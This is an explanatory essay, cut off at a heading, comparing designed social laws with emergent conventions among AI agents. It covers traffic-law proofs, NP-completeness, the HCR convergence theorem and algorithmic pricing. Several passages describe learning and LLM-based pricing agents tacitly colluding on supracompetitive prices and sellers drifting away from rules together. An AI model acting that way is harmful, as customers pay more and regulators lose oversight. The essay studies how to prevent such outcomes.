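# Designed Conventions and Emergent Norms in Populations of AI Agents, and Which Better Prevents Collusion

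## What conventions, norms and tacit collusion are

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or machines that act in a shared environment, each with its own goals. Examples include warehouse robots and the pricing programs of competing shops. Such agents get in each other's way, so they need common rules. The designer can write these rules before the agents start to run, or let the agents settle on them through repeated interaction.

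The computer scientists Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, use mobile robots to compare ways of coordinating agents. If a hundred robots, each with its own programmer, share a building, their paths will cross. A single programmer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. Without any advance plan, two robots on a collision course would have to negotiate or appeal to a central controller, and with enough robots the negotiation would be constant. A rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path avoids both problems. If all the robots obey it, no two meet head-on, and they need neither negotiation nor supervision.

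A designer cannot always write the rules first, because the society of agents may be unfamiliar or may change, and because working out good rules in advance is in general computationally intractable. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, therefore turned to rules that agents find for themselves. They give the example of manufacturing robots that have run for five years when a new batch of parts arrives. The robots can assemble the parts with either of two attachment widgets, but robots that pick different widgets face a costly conversion when they join their parts. The widgets came on the market two years after the robots did, so the designer could not have specified one in the robots' code, and the robots have to converge on one themselves.

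### Conventions, norms and social laws

Game theorists would put the robots' choice of side into a small table. Two agents choose at the same moment, and each cell gives the row agent's payoff and then the column agent's. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's coordination game each agent earns 1 if the two match and −1 if they do not. With the sides of a path as the two actions, it looks like this:

| | Left | Right |
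|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Right** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are Nash equilibria, sets of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. If one robot moved to the left while the other kept right, its payoff would drop from 1 to −1. The payoffs don't favour right over left, so the choice of rule is arbitrary, but either rule is stable once adopted.

The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 account of convention on this combination, and according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026) his account is still arguably the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to. The members must have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and each must want everyone to conform,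 provided that at least all but one do. There must also be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that they would have wanted everyone to follow on the same terms. Finally, all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The definition is stricter than that of a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no agent has a reason to change its own choice. Under a Lewis convention, each agent also wants the others to stick to theirs.

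Common knowledge is awkward to require of software, because a program that adjusts prices by trial and error has no beliefs about what other programs believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ken Binmore and Richard Moore among the philosophers who criticise the common-knowledge condition, and reports Tyler Burge's argument that people can follow a convention without suspecting that any alternative exists. A plainer definition, which fits robots as well as drivers, drops these demands on belief and treats a convention as a pattern of behaviour that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do, where another pattern would also have served.

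A norm is a shared expectation about what agents should do, usually backed by approval or sanctions. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks a convention acts against other people's wishes as well as his own, and they respond with reproach or distrust. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, distinguishes the two by the kind of problem they solve. Conventions solve coordination problems, where doing what others do does not conflict with self-interest. Social norms apply where interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating, and they may require an agent to give something up. Any sanctions are informal, ranging from gossip to ostracism.

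The second table from Shoham and Tennenholtz has this mixed character. They call it the cooperation game, though most readers will know it as the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −3, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

An agent scores higher by defecting, whatever the other agent does. It gets 3 instead of 1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each agent gets −2, although both would get 1 if they cooperated.

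A designer can get the agents out of this with a social law, which is set before they run and restricts which actions they may take in each state. If the law forbids defection, only the top-left cell remains. Shoham and Tennenholtz call any social law that leaves a single action a "convention", which would include "always cooperate". That law is not a convention by the definition above, because each agent would rather defect while the other cooperates. The term "designed convention" covers any convention or social law that somebody chooses ahead of time and gives to the agents.

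The 1997 model also assumes that a central authority guarantees compliance, which is often the hard part in practice. An enforced rule is a designed rule backed by monitoring and by consequences that change what the agents earn. An instruction to a pricing program not to overcharge is only a written rule until somebody checks the prices and takes money away for overcharging.

Cooperation can also survive without a designer in a repeated game, where the same agents play many times and can base each choice on what happened before, because an agent that defects now may face defection later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the economist Robert Sugden's view that "tit-for-tat", in which each player cooperates as long as the other does, could become a convention in this way. In the encyclopedia's example, two academics who swap houses every summer must each decide whether to leave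 the other's house tidy, and they need no contract to cooperate.

An emergent norm is a convention or norm that arises from repeated interaction without anyone choosing it. Tidy houses would be an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry treats these unplanned norms as the ones worth studying. Even when nobody chooses a norm, a committed minority may be able to pull a population towards the convention it prefers. A committed minority is a group of agents that always follows one convention whatever the others do.

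### Tacit collusion

Two shops that stop undercutting each other are in much the same position as the two academics, except that the shops' customers pay higher prices as a result. In tacit collusion, parties keep prices or trades at a jointly profitable level by adapting to each other, without agreement or communication. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes it as the ability of a few large sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits, at consumers' expense, with no explicit agreement. De Bijl's *Misconceptions about tacit collusion*, a blog post for the Dutch competition authority, describes it as an equilibrium that can emerge when firms meet in the market indefinitely.

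An agreed cartel can produce the same prices as tacit collusion. Its members talk to or pay each other to suppress competition, so they tend to leave evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) points out that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements. A customer cannot tell from a high price whether a cartel or tacit collusion caused it.

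Economists study collusion mainly in two market models. In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices. If their products are identical, customers all buy from the cheapest seller, so the firms undercut one another until price equals cost, as *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, and the market price falls as total output grows. Each firm holds back a little output because extra units lower the price of everything it sells, so the equilibrium price is above cost but below what a monopolist would charge. Colluding firms keep prices high in the Bertrand model and output low in the Cournot model.

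A supracompetitive price is one above the Nash equilibrium price of the one-period pricing game. Whether such a price amounts to collusion is disputed. Calvano and colleagues call it collusion only if the firms also follow a reward-and-punishment scheme that makes undercutting unprofitable. They illustrate the difference between supracompetitive pricing and collusion with an earlier study in which Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learning programs compete in a Cournot market.

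Q-learning is a trial-and-error algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. It keeps these estimates in a table with one cell for every pair of state and action. After each move, it shifts the cell for that move towards a new estimate, which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It usually picks the action with the highest value, but occasionally picks at random to explore. Waltman and Kaymak's programs restricted output, which looked like collusion. But programs with no memory of past moves, which could not punish rivals, restricted output even more. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn their best strategies.

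*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), which studies pricing agents built on the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, defines algorithmic collusion more broadly, as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without humans designing them to do so. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) assumes that only collusion can raise profits above the competitive level, which seems hasty given the memoryless programs. The distinction matters in practice because a high price that rests on bad learning may disappear when one firm installs better software, whereas one that rests on punishment is a convention in the full sense, which each firm has a reason to maintain.

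### The standard duopoly and the collusion index

Most of the pricing experiments use one small Bertrand market, which Calvano and colleagues took as their baseline. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each unit costs 1 to make. The quality of each product is 2, the value of buying nothing (the "outside option") is 0, and a differentiation parameter of 0.25 governs how readily customers switch for a better price. The closer that parameter is to zero, the more interchangeable the products. Demand follows a logit formula, in which firm 1's share of the potential customers is

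q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for the outside option. A firm that charges slightly more than its rival loses some customers and keeps the rest, so demand has none of the abrupt jumps of the textbook Bertrand model. The outside option matters too. As *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) notes, without it customers would have to buy at any price and the monopoly price would run off to infinity.

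Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives the two benchmark prices. If s is a firm's share of customers when both charge the same price p, neither firm can gain by changing its own price when

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s)

The solution is a price of about 1.473, at which each firm serves about 47 per cent of potential customers. This is the competitive price, and it is well above cost because the products differ. A single owner of both products would lose sales only when customers stopped buying altogether, not when they switched between products, so 2s replaces s in the condition and the price rises to about 1.925. This monopoly price gives the two firms their highest combined profit, but either could earn more in the short run by lowering its own price slightly.

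The collusion index places an average price between these benchmarks, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price. Suppose two pricing programs settle at an average of 1.73:

(1.73 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.257 / 0.452 ≈ 0.57

At 1.73, the programs' price is a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This figure isn't directly comparable with the index in Calvano and colleagues, the average profit gain, which is computed from profits instead of prices. Profits rise quickly just above the competitive price and flatten out near the monopoly price, so the same 1.73 gives about 0.78 on their scale. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports both versions, partly because the profit index turns negative when prices fall below the competitive level or climb so far past the monopoly price that customers stop buying. The benchmarks also depend on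 the number of sellers: with four firms instead of two, the same study puts the competitive price at 1.33 and the monopoly price at 2.05.

The duopoly also shows who gains and who loses from a convention. When both prices rise from 1.473 to 1.925, each firm's profit per hundred potential customers rises from about 22 to about 34. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6 per cent to 27 per cent, and the rest pay more. The convention would still pass Shoham and Tennenholtz's test for a "rational" social law, which requires the law to improve on what the agents could obtain without it, because customers do not appear in the payoff table. Bicchieri points out that many norms are not socially beneficial and that they are hard to get rid of once established.

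How smoothly the agents get along is therefore a poor guide to whether designed conventions or emergent norms are better. The better approach is the one that leads to fewer harmful stable outcomes, including those that harm outsiders, without hindering the agents' work too much. The last condition is needed because a crude enough rule can prevent almost any harm. Shoham and Tennenholtz noted that a law against all motion would prevent collisions between robots but would also keep every robot from reaching its destination.

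## Proofs about designing rules in advance

Shoham and Tennenholtz looked for traffic rules under which robots never collide and still reach their destinations in reasonable time. A ban on all motion would prevent collisions, but the robots would never reach their destinations. Their 1995 test case is a grid of n rows and n columns, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. Each of m robots receives destinations at unpredictable moments. In one time unit, a robot can move to a neighbouring point or stay where it is, and two robots collide if they are on the same point at the same time. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, except that the first move after a stop takes c units of each, where c is greater than 1.

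### Two traffic laws for a grid

Robots without sensors can follow Traffic Law 1. Each robot moves constantly along the same circuit, which snakes through every point of the grid, going right on odd rows and left on even ones. They all move at the same speed, so no robot catches up with the one ahead, and each passes its destination within a lap. But a lap of an n by n grid takes n² steps. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot whose destination is one point behind it must travel 9,999 steps.

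Traffic Law 2 is much faster, but it only works if each robot can detect others one point away. It lays a coarse grid of one-way streets over the original grid, with blocks of 2m by 2m points between them. Robots drive right along odd rows of the coarse grid, left along even rows, down odd columns and up even columns. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and ties go to the robot on a column. A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times, k, before it enters the block that contains its destination.

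The robot enters the block along the lowest row. When it reaches the end of the row or detects another robot in front, it stops and waits for 2n + ckm time units. From the end of the row, it must then reach a fixed corner in exactly 4m − 2 steps, visiting its destination on the way and taking any route that avoids the reserved lanes. Because every robot takes the same number of steps, a robot that entered earlier is always closer to the corner than one that entered later, so the two cannot meet.

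Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no collisions occur under this law if the number of robots is at most a constant multiple of √n. They also prove that a robot that could reach its destination alone in t time units needs at most t + 2n + o(n) units when other robots are present, where o(n) becomes negligible relative to n as the grid grows. A trip that would take n units alone therefore takes about 3n. Trips to distant destinations use hardly any extra energy, because a waiting robot can switch off its engine. If restarting takes little energy, say c = 1.5, the designer can drop the long wait, and the trip takes only about c times as long as it would alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that robots able to accelerate quickly and with little energy may be worth more than a sophisticated communication scheme.

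### The general problem of finding a useful law

People wrote these traffic laws by hand for one kind of building. Shoham and Tennenholtz built a general model to find out whether a computer could produce such laws for any system.

Each agent is always in one of n states (n now counts states, not rows), and all agents act at the same moment. An agent's next state depends partly on what the others do, so the model assigns each action a set of possible next states. For example, a car that turns left at a junction may reach the new road or collide with another car.

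A constraint forbids an action in every state where a given condition holds. A social law is a set of constraints, at most one for each action, that applies to all agents alike. A stricter law leaves each agent with fewer actions, but it can also reduce the possible results of the remaining actions, because the other agents can do less. For example, if oncoming cars have to wait, a left turn has only one possible result.

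The designer then picks some focal states, and every agent must be able to travel between them. In a warehouse these might be the loading points. A legal plan assigns to each state an action that the law permits there. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, some legal plan is guaranteed to take an agent from one to the other as long as the other agents obey the law. The Useful Social Law Problem is to find a useful law for a given system and its focal states, or report that none exists.

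In *Artificial Social Systems*, Moses and Tennenholtz use the term "golden mean problem" for the difficulty of deciding how strict a law should be. A lax law gives an agent many options, but it also leaves others free to interfere, so the agent may be able to guarantee very little. A harsh law prevents interference but may leave the agent no permitted way to reach its goal.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

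Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the Useful Social Law Problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would provide such an algorithm for all of them.

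The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem in logic. Its input is a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here is a formula with three clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not-x or y or not-z) and (not-x or not-y or z)

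The translation turns each clause into a state and each literal into an action. An agent starts in state 1 and must reach state 4, and these two are the focal states. In state 1 it can use the actions x, y and z, the literals of the first clause, and so on through the other clauses. An action moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the action for the opposite literal in every state, so x moves it forward only if the law forbids not-x. One further action always leads back to state 1.

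The table compares two laws for this agent.

| State | Actions that could move the agent on | Law A forbids not-x, not-y, not-z | Law B forbids not-x, not-y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | x, y, z | x, y and z all work | x and y work |
| **2** | not-x, y, not-z | y works | y and not-z work |
| **3** | not-x, not-y, z | z works | nothing works |

Law A is useful because the agent can play x, then y, then z. Under Law B, the agent gets stuck in state 3, where all three actions are forbidden. If forbidding a literal means making it false, Law A makes all three variables true, which satisfies the formula. Law B makes x and y true and z false, which fails the third clause. A variable is of no use if the law forbids both x and not-x, or neither. Choosing a useful law therefore means choosing an assignment that satisfies the formula, so an algorithm that always found useful laws quickly would also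 solve 3-SAT quickly. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A later proof, in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000), makes it seem less contrived that an action works only when the law forbids a different one. If one agent performs the action for a literal while another performs the action for its negation, both enter a state they can never leave. An agent can therefore safely use x only if nobody else may use not-x, much as a driver can safely keep right only if nobody else may keep left.

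Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a designer has to compute a law only once, whereas robots plan all the time, so a long computation may be acceptable. They add that this holds only if the system does not change afterwards, and that an exponential-time computation is still infeasible for large systems. Moses and Tennenholtz consider the problem's membership in NP partly good news, because a designer can guess a law together with the plans that go with it, have a computer check them quickly, and try again if they fail.

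They also observe that leaving conflicts to the agents does not remove the difficulty. Agents that try to negotiate a compromise in an arbitrary conflict face a small version of the same problem, and some of these conflicts will be intractable for them too. They also have to resolve the conflicts while working, usually with less time and computing power than a designer has. The proof is therefore a weaker argument against designed rules than it first appears, at least where the alternative is for agents to reason their way to a solution.

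### When finding a law is easy

NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all possible systems, and some kinds of system are much easier. Shoham and Tennenholtz first tried limiting the number of transitions that can change any one state to roughly log n, so that an agent has few options at a time. This bounded version of the problem is still NP-complete. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if three more conditions all hold:

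- The number of focal states stays below a fixed constant.
- Between any two focal states, some legal plan passes through the same sequence of states whatever the other agents do.
- Between any two focal states, some legal plan takes at most about log n / log log n steps.

If the designer drops any one of them and adds nothing in its place, the problem is NP-complete again. The limit on plan length comes from counting the possible plans. With log n options at each step, a plan of log n / log log n steps can go (log n)^(log n / log log n) ways, which equals n, and a computer can try that many. For an agent with 65,536 states, the base-2 logarithm is 16 and the logarithm of 16 is 4, so there are 16 options at each of 16/4 = 4 steps, or 65,536 sequences in all. If plans could run to 16 steps, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sequences.

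These limits are severe. Shoham and Tennenholtz expect some interesting applications to meet them but take no stance on the matter. Their own grid does not meet them, because any point can be a destination and a robot on a grid of 256 by 256 points (again 65,536 positions) needs 255 steps just to cross it. People who understood the layout designed Traffic Law 2 themselves rather than finding it through a general search.

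Modular agents are an easier case. Suppose an agent's state consists of about log n components, such as its location, its orientation and the position of its arm, each with a fixed number of settings, and that a change in any component depends on only a fixed number of laws. For example, a robot's change in location may depend on a rule about who gives way at junctions but not on a rule about closing windows. Under these assumptions, the number of candidate laws is polynomial, so a computer can go through them all.

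Knowledge of the particular setting also helps. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe a method by Onn and Tennenholtz that efficiently derives traffic laws for any two-connected network, which is one that stays connected when any single junction closes. Moses and Tennenholtz suggest giving agents a small set of routines that the designer has already checked against each other. To fill a glass with water, for example, an agent would first join the queue for the sink. Any plan built from these routines is safe without further checking.

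Wiebe van der Hoek, Mark Roberts and Michael Wooldridge, in *Social laws in alternating time* (2007), restated the problem in a logic for describing what groups of agents can bring about. The designer writes the objective as a formula, for instance that two trains are never in the same tunnel at the same time. Existing model checkers (programs that test whether a system satisfies a formula) can then be used routinely to check whether a given law achieves the objective. Deciding whether any suitable law exists is still NP-complete in their framework.

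### What changed in October 2026

Until recently, researchers had a sharper conjecture about the difficulty of 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed constant greater than 0. Adding some fixed number of variables would then always double the work.

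In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is 2 raised to a constant multiple of n log log n / √(log n), an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies supported their results with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation followed about a month later.

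A designer can therefore no longer cite the hypothesis as evidence that the hardest cases of the Useful Social Law Problem take exponential time. The proof that the problem is NP-complete still holds, because it only shows how to translate one problem into another and doesn't assume the hypothesis. The new running time is also far from polynomial. Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P versus NP, which would settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, is still open.

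The new algorithm may not speed up the search for laws even in theory. According to Computational Complexity, it brings nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating the law-finding problem could do the same. In practice, a designer who turns a law-finding problem into 3-SAT would use the same software as before. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the method behind today's practical solvers.

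### Choosing among useful laws

A system often has many useful laws, and the 1995 definition gives no reason to prefer Traffic Law 2 to the endless laps of Traffic Law 1. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz propose two criteria for choosing among useful laws. The first is minimality. A useful law is minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. A minimal law leaves agents as much freedom as possible, which helps when their goals or surroundings change. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz suggest that it may also be easier to enforce.

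They illustrate this with robots on a ring of stations. "Always move clockwise" is a useful law, but it leaves the robots no choice. The minimal law forbids a robot only from staying put if the station directly behind it is occupied, and from moving backwards unless the two stations behind it are free. Robots can still always move forward, so every station stays within reach, and the two prohibitions prevent all collisions between neighbours.

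Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether a useful law would stay useful if one prohibition were lifted is NP-hard in general. But they give a fast method for systems in which each agent starts with a fixed plan. The method goes through the plans step by step and forbids only those actions that would push the other agent off its plan.

The other criterion is simplicity. A simple law treats many states alike, so agents need fewer sensors to follow it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz illustrate this with overtaking on a country road. The usual rule lets drivers overtake when no car is coming, which assumes they can see oncoming cars. At night with poor headlamps, a flat ban may be better. Finding the simplest kind of law, in which the same actions are legal in every state, is also NP-hard.

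The two criteria can also conflict. On the ring, no law is both simple and minimal. "Always move clockwise" is simple, and the version with two prohibitions is minimal. Pricing rules involve the same choice. A flat cap is easy for a program to follow and for a regulator to check, but it also blocks price rises with innocent causes, such as higher costs.

### Laws that self-interested agents keep

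All of these results assume that agents obey the rules. That is reasonable if one company owns all the robots, but less so if rival companies own them. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, therefore looked for laws that an agent has no reason to break.

Tennenholtz's agents are cautious and judge each action by the worst payoff it might bring, a criterion known as maximin. He defends this with the example of a contractor who has promised a client a certain number of deliveries and needs to know how many are guaranteed. In a game between two agents, the law limits each to a set of allowed actions. The law is useful if each agent has an allowed action that guarantees some target payoff as long as the other obeys. It is stable if, in addition, no forbidden action guarantees more than the allowed ones do, and all of an agent's allowed actions guarantee the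 same amount.

Tennenholtz proves that a law with some freedom in it can be stable where no single prescribed pair of actions is. He describes two investors with four options, A to D. To see how this works, suppose that one investor's payoffs against the other's choice of A or B are as follows:

| Own choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 |
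| **D** | 2 | 0 |

If the designer tells one investor to choose A, the other can switch to D and get 2. If the designer tells that investor to choose B, the other can switch to C and get 2. But if the law only requires each investor to choose A or B, one who switches to C or D might get 0, so a cautious investor obeys the law and gets a certain 1. Each investor's freedom to choose between A and B deters the other from cheating.

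This stability depends heavily on the agents being cautious. Suppose the other investor chooses A 60 per cent of the time. D then earns 1.2 on average, which is more than 1, so an agent that maximises its average payoff will break the law. Q-learning programs estimate average rewards, not worst cases, so the theorem does not guarantee that they would comply. Tennenholtz finds that laws can also be more stable than conventions for agents that minimise regret, but minimising regret is also a worst-case criterion.

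Some games have no stable law. Deciding whether a game has a stable law that meets a given target is NP-complete, though it becomes easy if one agent has far fewer actions than the other. In the prisoner's dilemma from Shoham and Tennenholtz, the only stable law is "always defect". A designer has to change the payoffs to get self-interested agents to keep a law that requires cooperation.

### Costs, and rules written while agents run

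Changing payoffs requires monitoring and penalties, which cost money. Thomas Ågotnes and Michael Wooldridge added such costs to the theory in *Optimal Social Laws* (2010). In their model, the designer has several objectives of different value and each law costs something to implement, so the best law is the one with the greatest benefit after costs. They show how to formulate the search for this law as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which good software exists. The designer may therefore choose a rule that prevents slightly less harm if it is much cheaper to enforce.

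The remaining weakness is that a designer may not know the system well enough beforehand. The 1997 work on conventions let the agents find their own conventions. Some researchers have tried to keep the rules under the control of a designer, or at least a design procedure, while the agents run. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe a scheme by Briggs and Cook in which agents have a range of laws, from strict to lenient, and settle on one as they plan.

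Javier Morales and colleagues went further in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013). Their program monitors simulated cars at a road junction. When two cars collide, it writes a rule that forbids the move that led to the crash in that situation. It then tracks the outcomes and drops the rule if cars still crash when they obey it or stay safe when they break it. Nobody has to foresee every conflict, and the program can revise its rules when the traffic changes.

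Applying this to markets would be harder because the program has to detect conflicts. A crash is easy to detect, but the program can't distinguish a supracompetitive price from a competitive one without data on the sellers' costs and how customers respond to prices. Neither seller will report the problem, since both profit from it.

### The assumption that agents obey

In their conclusions, Shoham and Tennenholtz list "law-abiding citizenship" among the harder assumptions to relax, and ask how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Under Traffic Law 1 it would be very vulnerable, because the robots have no sensors, and if one stops, the next runs into it. But a robot gains nothing by stopping in front of another, because it would be in the crash too. A robot has more reason to break Traffic Law 2, since it might arrive sooner by skipping the long wait.

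Sellers have a stronger motive to abandon a rule. In the standard duopoly, a rule that both firms must charge the competitive price is self-enforcing in a single period, because neither firm can gain by breaking it alone. But both earn more if they move to the monopoly price together. Tennenholtz's stability test covers one agent breaking a rule at a time, in one encounter. Sellers meet repeatedly, and the danger is that they drift away from the rule together.

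Sellers could even use a social law to keep prices up, since the theory does not include customers. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz mention a cartel as an example of agents that need to reach consensus, because its members must coordinate their output to keep profits high and avoid a price war.

A regulator who wants the opposite result usually cannot reprogram the sellers' software. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz trace the idea of governing agents by law back to Naftaly Minsky, a software engineering researcher who faced a similar problem with systems made of many programs that could change. Minsky thought it unrealistic to build every program to follow the protocol. He defined a law as "an enforced specification of protocols" and enforced it in a layer outside the programs that had to comply.

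## Proofs and simulations of conventions that emerge

Even when a law is enforced, somebody has to know what it should forbid. Shoham and Tennenholtz turned to emergent conventions for cases where nobody knows this, such as an unfamiliar or changing society. Human societies also often form conventions without a designer. Software standards, for example, tend to spread long before anyone writes them into a regulation.

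### The highest cumulative reward rule

In each iteration of their 1997 model, two random members of a population of n agents play a game, such as choosing between left and right. Each agent has an update rule that determines when it changes its action. The rule can't mention particular actions or agents. For example, the designer of the manufacturing robots could not have named a widget that had not been invented yet. The rule can only use the agent's own past actions and payoffs, because agents rarely have statistics about the whole population.

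The update rule they study most closely is highest cumulative reward, or HCR. An agent adds up what each action has earned it over the last m iterations, and switches only if the action it isn't using has the higher total. If the totals are equal, it stays with its current action.

Here is how four agents might settle on a side of the path, with a payoff of 1 for a match and −1 for a clash. Agents 1 and 2 start on the left (L), agents 3 and 4 start on the right (R), and all totals start at zero.

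| Agents that meet | Result | Their new totals (left, right) | Sides of agents 1 to 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 3** | Clash | Agent 1: −1, 0. Agent 3: 0, −1 | R, L, L, R |
| **2 and 3** | Match | Agent 2: 1, 0. Agent 3: 1, −1 | R, L, L, R |
| **1 and 2** | Clash | Agent 1: −1, −1. Agent 2: 0, 0 | R, L, L, R |
| **1 and 3** | Clash | Agent 1: −1, −2. Agent 3: 0, −1 | L, L, L, R |
| **3 and 4** | Clash | Agent 3: −1, −1. Agent 4: 0, −1 | L, L, L, L |

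The first meeting leaves the population as divided as before, because the two agents swap sides. After the fifth, everyone is on the left, and every later meeting adds to the totals for left. Luck plays a large part, because if agent 4 had met agent 2 instead of agent 3 in the last round, those two would have swapped sides and the population would still be split.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that, in this game, HCR amounts to following the majority of the agents one has met. Agent 1 met one agent on the right and then two on the left, so it ended up on the left.

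### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem covers what Shoham and Tennenholtz call social agreement games. These are symmetric games between two agents with two actions each, in which no payoff is zero. When both agents choose the same action, their payoff must be positive for at least one of the two actions, and if it is positive for both, it must be the same. When they choose different actions, at least one agent must get a negative payoff. The coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma both qualify.

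Suppose every agent uses HCR, with a memory that is long compared with the payoffs and covers at least as many iterations as there are agents. Then, whatever actions the agents start with, the probability that they all follow the same convention gets arbitrarily close to 1 after enough iterations. Once they reach a convention, they never leave it. Each agent's payoff under that convention is at least what a cautious agent could have guaranteed itself beforehand, and is higher than that if any convention in the game gives every agent more.

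The proof relies on an extremely unlikely sequence of meetings. Two agents on the same side could meet repeatedly until all the others have forgotten their past. One of the two then meets the others one at a time, returning to its partner in between to bring its total back up. Any agent on the other side now has a blank record, so it loses a point and switches. This sequence is possible from any starting point, so it will eventually happen if the agents keep meeting. The argument gives only an exponential upper bound on the time this takes, which offers a designer no practical assurance.

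The result for the prisoner's dilemma is surprising, because mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium there. When two defectors meet, each loses 2. If they remember little else, cooperation's total of zero is higher, so both switch to it. Two cooperators earn 1 each and keep cooperating. HCR agents only compare past totals, so they never work out what they could have earned by defecting against a cooperator. In simulations, however, cooperation took so long to emerge that Shoham and Tennenholtz consider HCR useless for most practical applications of the cooperation game. In the coordination game, HCR was nearly as fast as any rule could be.

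The theorem also depends on the signs of the payoffs. If a designer adds 2 to every payoff in the coordination game, its equilibria stay the same, but even a clash now yields 1. An agent that starts on the left then sees its total for left rise after every meeting and never switches. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge this problem and suggest that agents could measure payoffs against their average so far. A seller's profits are usually positive, so a pricing program would need an adjustment like this.

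### How quickly a convention can form

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no rule based only on an agent's own experience can be faster than the order of n log n iterations. They adapt the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of picture cards. The first cards come quickly, but the last few take a long time because most packets now contain duplicates. Here the agents play the part of the cards. An agent that has met nobody has learnt nothing, so if it started on the wrong side, it is still there. After T iterations, the expected number of agents that have met nobody is about

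n × e^(−2T/n)

This falls below 1 only when T exceeds (n/2) × ln n, which is about 230 meetings for 100 agents and 3,450 for 1,000.

They then simulated the coordination game with 100 agents, running 4,000 trials for each setting, and found that any delay between updates slowed the agents down. They had thought it plausible that a short delay would help by keeping agents from reacting to too little information.

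Forgetting some past observations helped agents agree. When agents remembered everything, more than 85 per cent of them agreed within 800 iterations in 3,010 of the 4,000 trials. When they wiped their memory after each switch, this happened in 3,298 trials. Remembering only recent iterations also helped, as long as the window wasn't too short. Old observations mislead agents because the population has since changed. The best windows, in iterations, were two to three times the number of agents. With n agents and a window of 3n iterations, all the agents agreed in fewer than 3n log n iterations, or about 1,400 for 100 agents.

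The number of successful trials fell slowly as Shoham and Tennenholtz gave the agents more possible conventions to choose from, halving only after the number of conventions had more than quadrupled.

Emergence in this sense still involves a designer, who chooses the learning rule and memory length but not the convention. This is useful if any convention will do, but less reassuring if some possible conventions are harmful.

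### The naming game

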